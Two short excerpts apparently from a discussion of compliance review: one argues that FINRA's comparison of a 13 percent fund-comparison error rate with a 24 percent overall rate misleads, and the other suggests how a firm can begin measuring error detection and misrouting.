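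An average error rate can mislead. FINRA supports its proposal on fund comparisons by noting that 13 percent of those filings were noncompliant, compared with 24 percent of all filings made before use. Excluding new firms' filings lowers the 24 percent to about 6, so fund comparisons look riskier than most of what established firms file before use. FINRA may still be right to release fund comparisons sooner, since the harm from each fault and the drawbacks of waiting also matter, but the comparison with 24 percent doesn't show that they are low-risk.

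A firm with none of these measurements should start with detection and misrouting. Within weeks, it can get a first estimate of detection by planting errors and of misrouting by checking a random sample of routine messages. Estimating harm per error well takes years of complaints, but a rough figure is enough to prioritize recommendations over appointment reminders for review.
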